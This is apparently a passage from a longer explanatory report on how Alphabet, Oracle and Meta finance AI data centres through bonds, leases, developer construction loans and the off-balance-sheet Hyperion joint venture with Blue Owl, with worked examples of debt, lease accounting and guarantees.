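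### How the bonds reach ordinary savers

Many people own Alphabet's bonds through a fund, though few buy them directly. A bond index fund copies a published list of bonds and usually holds each company's bonds in proportion to how much that company has borrowed. If a company doubles its debt while everyone else's stays the same, its share of the fund roughly doubles. The fund's manager buys the new bonds whether or not they look like a good deal.

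Pension funds and life insurers have promised payments decades into the future, so they want bonds that last as long. Most companies borrow for shorter periods, which makes 30-year and 40-year bonds from a highly rated company useful to these investors.

Long bonds can lose a lot of value even if the borrower never misses a payment. Suppose a bond pays 5% a year, and investors then start to demand 5.5% from the same company. A two-year bond would fall in price by about 0.9%. A 30-year bond would fall by about 7.3%, because its owner would receive the lower rate for 28 more years. A pension fund that holds the bond to maturity still receives every payment, but a fund that has to sell early takes the loss.

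### Borrowing in euros

American companies have long sold bonds in foreign currencies. They may do this to borrow more cheaply, reach new lenders, or match their debt to the currencies they earn and spend abroad. The dollar market is also finite, and a company that returns to it every few weeks has to keep offering more to the same investors.

Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) measured euro borrowing by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in *Big tech, big debt*, an August article on the European Central Bank's blog. The five had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, slightly over 1% of the main indices for euro corporate bonds. Someone with €10,000 in a fund that tracks such an index has therefore lent them a little over €100. Their share of new bonds from non-financial companies was close to 10%, so their weight in the indices will keep rising if they go on borrowing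 at this rate.

In the year to March 2026, the same companies accounted for 15% of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. Duquerroy and colleagues also saw benefits for Europe, because the newcomers brought longer maturities, higher credit ratings and more exposure to technology, which has about a third of the weight in euro-area indices that it has in comparable US ones.

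The ECB was more cautious in November. In *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market*, Box 4 of its *Financial Stability Review*, Vaz Cruz (2026) looked at what happens when investors' holdings become concentrated in a few issuers. The hyperscalers' share has risen fastest among long-dated bonds, which lose the most when spreads widen. According to the ECB's summary of the box, early evidence suggests that insurers and pension funds hold modestly more hyperscaler debt than its share of the market would imply. In the same summary, the ECB points to a mismatch between long-term debts and AI equipment that loses its value quickly.

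The box also found that euro credit spreads now move more closely with US share prices. European investors often hold corporate bonds partly to offset losses on shares. If disappointing AI earnings hit both at once, the bonds will give less protection. The evidence that insurers are overweight is still early and the amount is modest, which justifies watching their holdings but doesn't show that European pensions are in trouble.

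### Has heavy borrowing raised the price of debt?

Duquerroy and colleagues found that spreads on the hyperscalers' euro bonds had risen at every maturity, and that the increases followed news of higher AI spending and of more bonds to come. Investors ordered heavily until about the middle of 2026, when orders began to fall relative to the amount on offer. Spreads rose partly because of the extra supply and partly because lenders had become less certain about earnings over the next few years. These two causes are hard to separate, because an announcement of higher spending usually implies both more bonds and more money invested for uncertain returns.

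Other companies have barely been affected so far. Up to 20 August, spreads for other euro borrowers had remained stable and demand for euro-area companies' new bonds had held up, although some of those companies reportedly avoided selling on the same day as a hyperscaler. Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that the hyperscalers' borrowing costs had risen in both dollars and euros, but that the effects on similar corporate bonds were "small and temporary" and government bond yields had not been significantly affected (Lagarde, 2026). The Federal Reserve also found that investment-grade spreads as a whole had changed little between May and November.

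BNP Paribas, a French bank, forecasts that hyperscalers will issue about $400 billion of bonds in 2027 and expects the long rally in corporate bonds to end, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Duquerroy and colleagues describe how very large deals could affect other companies' bonds. Investors have limited room on their books, so they may sell those bonds to make space for the new ones, and index funds may do so automatically. Investors who expect more bonds next year at wider spreads also have a reason to wait.

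### How much more could they borrow?

Alphabet's long-term debt was about $126 billion after the August sale. At the third-quarter rate, its operating income would be about $162 billion a year, so the debt equals a little over nine months of operating income. If all the debt cost 5% a year, the interest would be $6.3 billion, and operating income would cover it about 26 times. If the debt doubled and the rate rose to 6%, operating income would still cover the interest almost 11 times.

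At the end of June Alphabet also had $142 billion more in cash and securities than it owed. The $25 billion August sale did not change that figure much, because it added about as much cash as debt. Credit-rating agencies often rate the hyperscalers AA- or higher, near the top of the scale, while most euro-area companies are rated between A and BBB, the lowest investment-grade band.

This supports the argument that such companies issue bonds by choice rather than necessity. ING's *Why eurozone capital markets offer an advantage* made that case after Alphabet first borrowed in euros. It argued that technology companies could still cover their investment from operating cash flow, and that the bonds showed a change in how they preferred to fund themselves more than a rise in leverage. Cash flow no longer covered investment at Amazon over its latest twelve months or at Alphabet over its latest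 two quarters, but Alphabet could still stop borrowing for a while if it had to.

The opposing argument is that Alphabet's debt is growing quickly. Its long-term debt was $49 billion at the start of 2026 and rose by $77 billion in about eight months. Another year at that pace would take it to about $240 billion. The gap between Alphabet's spending and its operating cash flow is also widening. If fourth-quarter operating cash flow matched the third quarter's, the company's spending plans would leave it $21 billion to $31 billion short for the quarter. A gap of that size every quarter would use up $142 billion in about 14 to 20 months. However, operating cash flow grew by 13% over the first nine months of the year and may well grow further, and Alphabet can cut its spending plans. It has said it will give more detail on 2027 spending with its fourth-quarter results.

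Debt is only part of what Alphabet has promised to pay. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some due after 2031. That is more than eight times its long-term debt. Like the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion, this sum cannot simply be added to debt, but a company with large fixed commitments has less freedom to cut spending when income falls.

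Duquerroy and colleagues caution that the credit ratings depend on agencies' assumptions about how fast AI revenue and borrowing will grow. If those assumptions prove wrong, investors will have charged too little for the risk.

Higher long-term interest rates would do these companies little direct harm. The rate on existing fixed-rate bonds would stay the same. An extra percentage point on $115 billion of new debt would cost Alphabet $1.15 billion a year, less than 1% of its operating income. But higher rates make distant profits worth less today. An AI project that will pay $1 billion in ten years is worth $676 million now at an interest rate of 4%, and $558 million at 6%. Some data centres that looked profitable when planned would no longer justify their cost.

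The Bank of England said in November that demand for capital from AI investment may be adding to upward pressure on real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world. Government bond yields in several advanced economies were near two-decade highs, though the Bank attributed the rise in UK yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth. AI's contribution is uncertain, but if it does raise rates, governments, homeowners and smaller companies will also pay more to borrow, and they don't have Alphabet's profits to cover the extra interest.

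## Oracle and the developers who borrow against its leases

Oracle built its business on database software and now rents out computing power for AI on a scale that its income can't pay for. At 31 August 2026 it owed $125.3 billion in bonds and loans, according to its 10 September results release, which equals more than four and a half years of its operating income. Alphabet owed about the same after its August bond sale, but that was little more than nine months of Alphabet's operating income. In the quarter to August, Oracle earned $6.7 billion of operating income and paid $1.4 billion of interest, so its income covered the interest 4.7 times.

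### Cash, contracts and leases

Oracle's free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in that quarter and minus $28.7 billion over twelve months. During the quarter, customers paid $11.4 billion in advance for computing services. Without those payments, the quarter's free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion.

Oracle justifies spending so much by pointing to its remaining performance obligations, the money customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. These were $664 billion at the end of August, almost ten times Oracle's revenue in its last financial year. Oracle can collect the money only if it opens the data centres and the customers can pay.

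OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accounts for nearly half of the total. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle over roughly five years. In July, S&P estimated OpenAI's share at around half of the total, which was then $638 billion (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). The financial analyst Rod Dubitsky, a persistent critic of Oracle's credit ratings, puts it at about 45% of the August figure in *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Both estimates come to roughly $300 billion. Oracle disclosed in December 2025 that Meta and Nvidia are also customers.

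To serve these customers, Oracle has agreed to rent many buildings that don't exist yet. At 30 November 2025 it had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to the filing quoted by TechRadar. Three months earlier the figure was $100 billion, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Some of those leases have since started and Oracle may have signed others, so the total will have changed. If the average term is 17 years, the rent on the $248 billion comes to about $14.6 billion a year, more than half of Oracle's current operating income.

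The leases also last much longer than the customer contracts. If Oracle rents a building for 15 years and OpenAI commits to five, Oracle has to find someone to pay for the other ten. That could benefit Oracle, because finished buildings with a power supply may be scarce in the 2030s. Dubitsky treats the gap as one of the main weaknesses in Oracle's finances, along with the possibility that customers can exit their contracts in circumstances where Oracle can't exit its leases.

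### From a signed lease to a construction loan

Developers own most of these buildings and borrow most of the construction cost. A developer first secures land, permits and a grid connection. Few banks will lend much at this stage, because the site has no tenant. But in September 2026, a dozen insurers and other institutions agreed to provide a $2 billion credit line for early-stage sites to Vantage, a large private developer that builds for Oracle. Vantage can draw, repay and redraw the money over five years and add more sites as collateral (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet*).

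Oracle's signature on a lease makes the site much easier to finance. The developer usually puts the land and the lease into a special-purpose vehicle, which applies for a construction loan. The banks look mainly at Oracle's credit rating, because Oracle's rent will repay the loan. A few banks commit to the whole loan and then sell parts of it to other banks and funds, a process called syndication. If the original banks can't find enough buyers, they have to keep more of the loan than they planned or sell it at a discount.

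The developer draws the loan in stages during construction. When the building is ready, Oracle installs the chips and starts paying rent. Suppose a building costs $10 billion without its chips, and the developer puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7%. Repaying the loan in equal instalments over 15 years would cost about $878 million a year. If Oracle pays $1 billion a year in rent and covers the running costs itself, the developer has $122 million a year left over. At 8%, the instalments would rise to $935 million a year and the margin would shrink to $65 million.

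OpenAI's payments let Oracle afford the rent, but Quirke notes that Oracle still owes it in full if OpenAI pays late. The developer's lenders therefore lose money only if Oracle also fails to pay, or if the building is never finished and the rent never starts. They would then have to find another tenant or sell the site.

### Why a signed lease is not yet a liability

When Oracle signs a lease on an unbuilt data centre, accountants treat the contract much like an order for goods that have yet to arrive, because neither side has done what it promised. US rules therefore require the tenant to disclose the commitment in the notes to its accounts, and to record a liability on the day the landlord makes the building available.

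A company with $20 billion of assets and $10 billion of borrowings might sign a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year on a building due in two years. Until the building is handed over, the lease doesn't change the company's balance sheet, and the $15 billion commitment appears only in the notes. At handover, the company records a liability of about $9.7 billion, the present value of the rent at 6% interest, and an asset of the same size for the right to use the building. Its assets rise to $29.7 billion and its combined borrowings and lease liabilities to $19.7 billion, although it borrows no cash that day.

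The borrowings line would still show $10 billion. Most property leases are "operating leases", which companies report on a separate line, so a headline debt figure may leave them out. Rating agencies generally add them back when they judge how much a company owes.

Oracle's lease liabilities have grown quickly as buildings have opened. The amounts below, from the company's accounts, leave out anything due within a year.

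| Date | Long-term borrowings | Long-term operating lease liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | $85.3 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 30 November 2025 | $100.0 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 31 May 2026 | $122.3 billion | $26.6 billion |
| 31 August 2026 | $117.7 billion | $30.6 billion |

Oracle's long-term borrowings fell by $4.6 billion in the latest quarter, but its long-term lease liabilities rose by $3.9 billion, so the total barely changed, at about $148 billion. Most of the leases that Oracle disclosed in November 2025 were due to start by the middle of 2028, so lease liabilities should keep growing until then even if Oracle signs no new leases.

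### What has happened at the Vantage sites

In 2025 banks arranged about $38 billion of loans for two Vantage campuses that Oracle will rent and OpenAI will use. The larger, Frontier, is in Shackelford County, Texas. Vantage plans to spend more than $25 billion there on ten buildings with 1.4 gigawatts of power, according to Ad Valorem's *Frontier Gigawatt Buildout* (2026), an investment firm's note. The first building was due in the second half of 2026 and the last in 2028.

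The other campus, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, accounts for about $15 billion of the loans. The banks reportedly had trouble selling the $38 billion package to other lenders, according to *美国反对浪潮加剧* (张雅琦, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Construction has gone well, and two buildings have reached their full height, but the campus depends on a new high-voltage line for its electricity. The company that wants to build the line changed its application so often that the state's Public Service Commission lost patience. On 6 August 2026 the commission withdrew its finding that the application was complete, according to *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (Tomich, 2026).

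The power company applied again on 18 September, which restarted the legal timetable. Aterio, a research firm that tracks data centres, expects partial power in December 2027 and full power in October 2028, or in April 2029 in its slower scenario. 张雅琦 considers the slower scenario more realistic because the commission has extended its review in every comparable case. Udinmwen (2026), in *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*, puts the partial supply at 310 megawatts, less than a quarter of what the campus needs.

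Delay is expensive for a project financed with debt. If Vantage had drawn the whole $15 billion at 7%, the interest would be about $88 million a month, with no rent to pay it. Developers normally set money aside for interest during construction, but they base the amount on the planned schedule. Construction loans also tend to run for only a few years, so a long delay can leave a developer trying to refinance a building that has no power.

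Oracle has also agreed to pay about $1.1 billion for equipment to stabilise the local grid. Wisconsin requires very large electricity customers to have a credit rating of at least A- or to post collateral, and Oracle's rating is well below that. 张雅琦 reports that the total guarantee exceeds $7 billion and that Oracle expects the bank letters backing it could cost $100 million a year or more.

A third project has gone worse. In 2025 about 20 banks lent $18 billion to the developers of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle has also agreed to rent. In the summer of 2026 the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. Peck (2026) explains in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that the notice does not cancel the lease. Oracle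 says the project is on schedule.

The notice offers Oracle's bondholders some comfort, Peck suggests, because Oracle may not have to pay for a building it can't use. But the banks that financed the building will have to wait longer for the rent they were counting on. Bonds tied to other data centres leased to Oracle fell when the news broke and partly recovered by the end of the day. By November the New Mexico loan had traded at 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky.

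That price implies doubt about full repayment on time, though buyers at 90 cents clearly expect to get most of their money back. The delays so far have come from permits and power lines, and they show no sign of weak demand for AI. The lenders are still exposed because they counted on a completion date as well as a tenant when they made the loans. Dubitsky counts five flagship campuses being built for Oracle, and one was running in mid-November, with about 8% of the planned capacity.

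### When a stronger company backs the tenant

Many companies that want to rent data centres have no credit rating that a bank would accept. Fluidstack, a young cloud company that rents out AI chips, had this problem in 2025 when it wanted space from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was converting its sites to AI. Neither company had enough income to reassure lenders, so Google supported Fluidstack.

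In August 2025 Fluidstack signed ten-year leases, worth about $6.7 billion in total, at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York State. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack failed to pay. In exchange, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf. Google later backed another $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a site in Abernathy, Texas.

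In October 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary then sold $3.2 billion of high-yield bonds, due in 2030 and paying 7.75% interest, to fund construction at Lake Mariner. Once the buildings are open, the leases should bring in about $670 million a year before running costs, which would comfortably cover the $248 million of annual interest.

Google has not guaranteed the bonds themselves. If TeraWulf ran out of money before finishing construction, Fluidstack would owe no rent on the unfinished buildings, and Google's promise might cover little. The bonds also fall due about halfway through the leases, so TeraWulf will have to refinance whatever it hasn't repaid by 2030. These risks help explain why investors wanted 7.75% even though Google was backing the tenant.

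Google spent almost nothing at the start and gained a stake in TeraWulf, the landlord, and the prospect of more computing capacity for Fluidstack, which might use Google's chips. The Federal Reserve described this kind of support in November, and Lichtenberg reports its finding that developers use the leases of large technology companies to finance construction. If Fluidstack defaults, Google will bear part of TeraWulf's loss. Alphabet could pay $3.2 billion from about a week of operating income at its third-quarter rate, but a slump that made Fluidstack default would probably trigger other companies' guarantees as well.

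By the autumn of 2026, lenders to AI data-centre projects had become more demanding. In October, Volta was trying to raise $5 billion for a Norwegian data-centre project backed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw signs of nervousness in the high interest rate and a provision linked to credit ratings. One deal is limited evidence, since a project in Norway may have problems of its own.

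### Refinancing a finished building

Construction lenders expect repayment soon after a building opens, and some raise the interest rate over time to encourage borrowers to repay quickly. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup in October 2026 for 364 days at 2.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the margin rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days, according to Ad Valorem.

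A building with a tenant is a much safer asset than a building site, so its owner can usually replace the construction loan with cheaper, longer-term debt. One way is securitisation, in which the developer moves one or more finished buildings into a special-purpose vehicle that sells bonds to repay the construction lenders. The vehicle then uses the rent to pay the bondholders in a fixed order. Vantage sold the first bonds of this type backed by data centres in 2018.

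Suppose three buildings bring in $100 million a year after costs, and the vehicle sells $1 billion of bonds in three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Interest each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $700 million | 5% | $35 million |
| Middle | $200 million | 7% | $14 million |
| Junior | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |

Interest totals $59 million, which the rent covers easily. If tenants who pay half the rent leave, income falls to $50 million. The senior and middle classes still receive their $49 million, but the junior class gets only $1 million of the $10 million it is owed. So the senior bonds can earn a high rating even when the junior ones are risky.

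This protection works best when the buildings have many unrelated tenants. It is weaker for a large AI campus with one tenant, because all the rent stops if that tenant stops paying. These bonds usually need refinancing after about five years. If the owner can't refinance, spare rent typically goes towards repaying the bonds, and the owner gets no income from the property until it finds new lenders.

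Private lenders compete for the same business. In June 2026 the investment firm Blue Owl provided $975 million to refinance Project Helios, a fully leased data centre in northern Virginia (Pascus, 2026, *Blue Owl Capital Provides $975M for Northern Virginia Data Center*). Banks that finance construction are counting on many such deals. The developers of Oracle's campuses will need to refinance tens of billions of dollars within a few years of each other, and a fall in Oracle's credit rating would raise borrowing costs for all of them.

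### Oracle's rating and the cost of insuring its debt

In December 2025 the rating agency Fitch graded Oracle BBB, the second-lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook. Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks, meaning they were considering a cut, according to CreditSights. Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reported that on 9 July 2026 S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB-, one step above high yield, with a stable outlook. Oracle's shares rose 2.7% that day.

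S&P's reasons for the downgrade included rising investment, an uncertain path to profit and heavy reliance on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). S&P raised its forecast for Oracle's capital expenditure in the financial year to May 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion. It expected free cash flow of about minus $42 billion that year, nearly twice the shortfall it had previously forecast. It called OpenAI a key credit risk. 董 explains in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centres for their own services if an AI customer failed, but Oracle has much less work of its own to fill them.

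Another cut by S&P would take Oracle into high yield on that agency's scale. Many bond indices use the middle of three agencies' ratings, so that cut alone would not necessarily force index funds to sell. Investors had already begun to treat the debt as close to high yield by mid-July, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 24 September, Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. Higher interest rates explain part of that discount.

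A credit default swap gives a cleaner measure of worry about default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium on Oracle's debt rose after the force majeure notice. In October, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that more investors were buying protection against default by Oracle and CoreWeave. By 12 November the premium was around 300 basis points, up from under 60 a year earlier, according to Dubitsky. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt therefore cost about $300,000 a year.

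If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a swap seller who collects that premium of 3% a year breaks even when the chance of default is about 5% a year, or 23% over five years. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers want a profit for bearing the risk, and banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords may push the premium up by buying swaps to protect themselves.

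Critics think the ratings are still too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepts that agencies can give a company time to prove its plans but argues that the figures also have to make sense. Dubitsky would put Oracle about six steps lower, because he calculates its debts at 9.3 times yearly earnings. CreditSights calculated 2.8 times in December 2025. Oracle borrowed more in the meantime, but the gap is so wide that it must come largely from what each counts as debt. Dubitsky is right that Oracle can't walk away from its leases. But adding rent on unopened buildings to debt, and comparing the total with earnings from the buildings already open, will make any fast-growing tenant look close to failure.

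### Oracle's answer

Oracle says that its customers are paying for much of the expansion. Some pay in advance so that Oracle can buy chips, and others buy the chips themselves and supply them for Oracle to run. In June 2026 Oracle valued the hardware covered by these arrangements at $75 billion. In September it said that the more than $30 billion of AI contracts it had just signed would have "no incremental impact on its plans to raise capital", and that demand for AI computing was still growing faster than supply.

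Oracle has also limited its own borrowing. In February 2026 it said it would raise up to $50 billion from debt and shares and issue no further bonds that calendar year. Within days it had raised $30 billion of this from bonds and from preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. It has kept to the plan so far. In the quarter to August it sold $20 billion of new shares, repaid $4.2 billion of debt and issued no bonds.

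The advance payments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, and they leave customers with more to lose if a project fails. But Oracle is getting the cash earlier than it otherwise would, so it will have to provide the services later without being paid again. Oracle describes the payments in its accounts as having a "significant financing component", which means part of the arrangement works like a loan from the customer. Dubitsky argues that the payments don't belong in operating cash flow at all.

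Even when chips are prepaid, Oracle still has to pay rent on the buildings that house them. Its promise about bonds covers only its own borrowing and expires at the end of December 2026, while developers can keep borrowing against its leases. S&P forecasts that Oracle will have a cash shortfall of $42 billion in the year to May 2027. If that is right, about $37 billion of the shortfall was still to come at the end of August, more than the $36 billion of cash Oracle then held. After using up that cash, Oracle will depend on OpenAI and its other customers paying on schedule, or on investors lending it more.

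## Meta's Hyperion data centre: debt held by a separate company

Meta is building an AI data centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The campus will have a capacity of just over two gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and agreed to rent the finished campus. A company on Blue Owl's side borrowed $27.3 billion to pay for it.

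Oracle's landlords can borrow because Oracle signs leases of 15 years or more. Meta signed for only four years, far too short a time to repay the debt, so it also guaranteed the campus's value if it left. The lenders depend on Meta for almost all of their repayment, but the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

### The joint venture and the borrower

Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). Each side promised to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Chips are not listed among these costs, so Meta will presumably buy them itself.

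Meta contributed land and partly finished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. That payment probably returned the amount by which Meta's contribution exceeded its 20% share of the venture. If $7 billion bought the other 80%, Meta's share was worth about $1.75 billion. Meta's (2026) quarterly report for the three months to March gives a similar figure, valuing the stake at $1.83 billion at the end of December. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an online guide to the deal, suggests instead that the payment covered everything Meta had spent.

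The borrower is Beignet Investor LLC, a special-purpose vehicle for the Blue Owl funds' side of the venture. Beignet sells bonds and puts the proceeds into the venture, which builds the campus. From 2029 Meta will pay rent to the venture, which will pass money on to its owners. Beignet will use its share to pay the bondholders.

Beignet borrowed more than its share of the building costs, which is $21.6 billion (80% of $27 billion). It probably borrowed the extra to pay interest until rent begins in 2029. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year and began accruing when Beignet sold them, more than three years before the first rent is due.

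InforCapital reports that the owners contributed about $2.5 billion of equity, roughly 8% of the money raised. Most of the $7 billion in cash from Blue Owl's side must therefore have been borrowed. With so little equity, a modest fall in the value of the campus would expose the lenders to losses if they had no promise from Meta.

### The bonds and their buyers

According to MTS, Beignet priced the bonds on 16 October 2025 at an interest rate of 6.581%, or 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds. Beignet will repay the principal gradually until 30 May 2049, so it never has to refinance the full amount at once. It sold the bonds under Rule 144A. Only S&P rated them, at A+, its fifth-highest grade.

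A few investors bought nearly all of the debt. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Together, the two firms held over three-quarters of the debt.

Within about a week the bonds rose from 100 cents on the dollar to more than 110, which gave Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion. If Beignet pays only interest until 2029 and equal yearly instalments after that, a price of 110 corresponds to a yield of about 5.6%. Beignet had agreed to pay a percentage point more, which initially costs it about $270 million a year. The lenders clearly got a good deal, though Beignet might not have been able to borrow the whole sum at 5.6%, because the price came from trades in much smaller amounts.

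### A four-year lease and a sixteen-year guarantee

Each building at Hyperion has its own lease, with a first term of four years and options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta has committed to pay about $12.31 billion for the first terms, or about $3.1 billion a year. The total is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, before interest.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee. If it ends a lease or declines to renew, and certain other conditions are met, it will pay the venture any shortfall between the property's value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds, which also cap what Meta could owe, start at about $28 billion in total for all the buildings and fall over time.

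The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, and the last bond payment is due in 2049. Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years. On each of those dates, it either renews the lease and keeps paying rent, or leaves and may have to pay under the guarantee. If it renews after year 16, the final lease term runs to about 2049, so Meta would owe rent for roughly the whole period that the guarantee doesn't cover.

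The lenders are fully covered only if the threshold stays above the debt. Michael Cembalest, an analyst at JPMorgan, says it does on every date, according to MTS. The detailed schedule went only to institutions eligible to buy the bonds, so outsiders can't check his claim. They also can't see the "other conditions" mentioned in Meta's filing, which could matter a great deal in a dispute.

The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), published six weeks before the bond sale.

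### What a guarantee is worth to lenders

Suppose a vehicle owes $26 billion when its tenant leaves, and the site then sells for $15 billion, leaving the lenders $11 billion short. If the tenant has guaranteed the whole debt, the tenant pays the $11 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If the contract caps the tenant's payment at $8 billion, the lenders lose $3 billion, or about 12% of what they were owed.

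The table shows the same $26 billion debt at four sale prices, ignoring legal and selling costs.

| Site sells for | Lenders' loss with no guarantee | Tenant pays under a full guarantee | Tenant pays with an $8 billion cap | Lenders' loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | None | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| $20 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | None |
| $15 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion |
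| $5 billion | $21 billion | $21 billion | $8 billion | $13 billion |

A capped guarantee protects lenders well against a moderate fall in value but poorly against a collapse, which is also when a tenant is most likely to leave. If Meta gave up Hyperion because it needed less computing power for AI, other AI companies might well be cutting back too, and few buyers would want a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana.

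A full guarantee also gives the tenant more reason to stay. At Hyperion's rent, four more years would cost Meta about $12 billion. If leaving cost $11 billion, Meta might as well pay about $1 billion more and keep using the buildings, even if it no longer needed all of them.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

A company that controls another generally has to consolidate it, meaning it adds the other company's assets and debts to its own accounts. The majority shareholder usually has control, but shareholdings are a poor guide when a company's owners have put in little money and contracts settle most important matters. US accounting rules call such a company a variable interest entity, and its "primary beneficiary" must consolidate it, however few shares that beneficiary owns.

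Longport's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* sets out the two conditions a company must meet to be an entity's primary beneficiary. The company must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and it must bear potentially significant losses or have a right to significant benefits. A company that meets only one condition does not consolidate the entity.

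Meta reported in its filing that its maximum exposure to losses from the venture was $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. That consists of its $2.37 billion stake, $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion it still has to put into construction. Actual losses could be smaller, but the maximum is significant next to Meta's own bonds, which came to $58.75 billion on the same date.

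Meta's case therefore depends on whether it has power over the decisions that most affect the venture's performance. It concluded that these are decisions about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta says it cannot direct these activities and so is not the primary beneficiary.

Critics reply that Meta has the real control. Blue Owl controls the venture's board, according to Longport, but Meta manages the construction, administration and property, and will be the only tenant. Meta also decides whether the campus will need a new tenant. If Meta stays for 20 years, Blue Owl will not need to use its power over remarketing the campus while the bonds are outstanding.

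Meta's answer has merit because routine management has little effect on the owners' returns while Meta pays a fixed rent. The large gains and losses would come after Meta left, when Blue Owl would be choosing the next tenant or buyer. But Meta also manages construction, a major source of risk in a $27 billion project, so reasonable accountants could disagree about which decisions matter most.

The venture owns the campus, while a separate company, Beignet, owes the bonds. If Meta had to consolidate the venture, the campus would appear in Meta's accounts, but accountants would count the bonds as Meta's debt only if they decided that Meta also controlled Beignet.

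### How four years of rent become the recorded liability

Meta will record a lease liability when it can start using the buildings, as Oracle does. The size of that liability depends on how many years of rent Meta counts. Under US rules, a tenant counts the fixed term and adds a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew.

If Meta pays $3.08 billion at the end of each year, the present value of four years' rent at 6% interest is

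$3.08 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻⁴) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $10.7 billion.

The same rent for 20 years would have a present value of about $35.3 billion. The short lease therefore cuts the liability by more than two-thirds, although Meta might occupy the buildings for all 20 years. According to MTS, S&P assumes eight years of rent when it calculates Meta's debts, which is longer than the first term.

A guarantee becomes part of the liability when payment is "probable". Meta says payments under this guarantee are not probable and has recorded no liability for it.

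These two judgements are in tension, but both can be true. To leave out the renewals, Meta has to treat leaving as a real possibility, yet it can leave out the guarantee only if it thinks a payment is unlikely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Meta renews and, if it leaves, a 50% chance that the campus is worth less than the threshold. Renewal is then not reasonably certain, and the chance of a payment is only 15%. But the position becomes harder to defend if the value of data centres falls, because a payment becomes more likely and Meta has a stronger reason to renew to avoid it.

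Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta had laid the financial groundwork for a much larger Hyperion than the one in the $27 billion venture. If Meta is expanding the campus, it seems unlikely to abandon the first part after four years, though it could later move its work into the newer buildings.

### Challenges to the accounting

Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, listed the decision not to consolidate the venture as a critical audit matter in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). The article called this a rare warning. Auditors use the label for judgements that were especially difficult or subjective to audit. It does not mean that Ernst & Young thought Meta was wrong.

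Moody's has made the broader criticism that hyperscalers' accounts can understate what the companies have committed to pay, because short first terms and residual value guarantees don't always appear as liabilities (Capacity, *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing*, 2026). The Hyperion guarantee fits that description, although Meta discloses the $28 billion threshold and the $45.99 billion exposure in the notes to its accounts.

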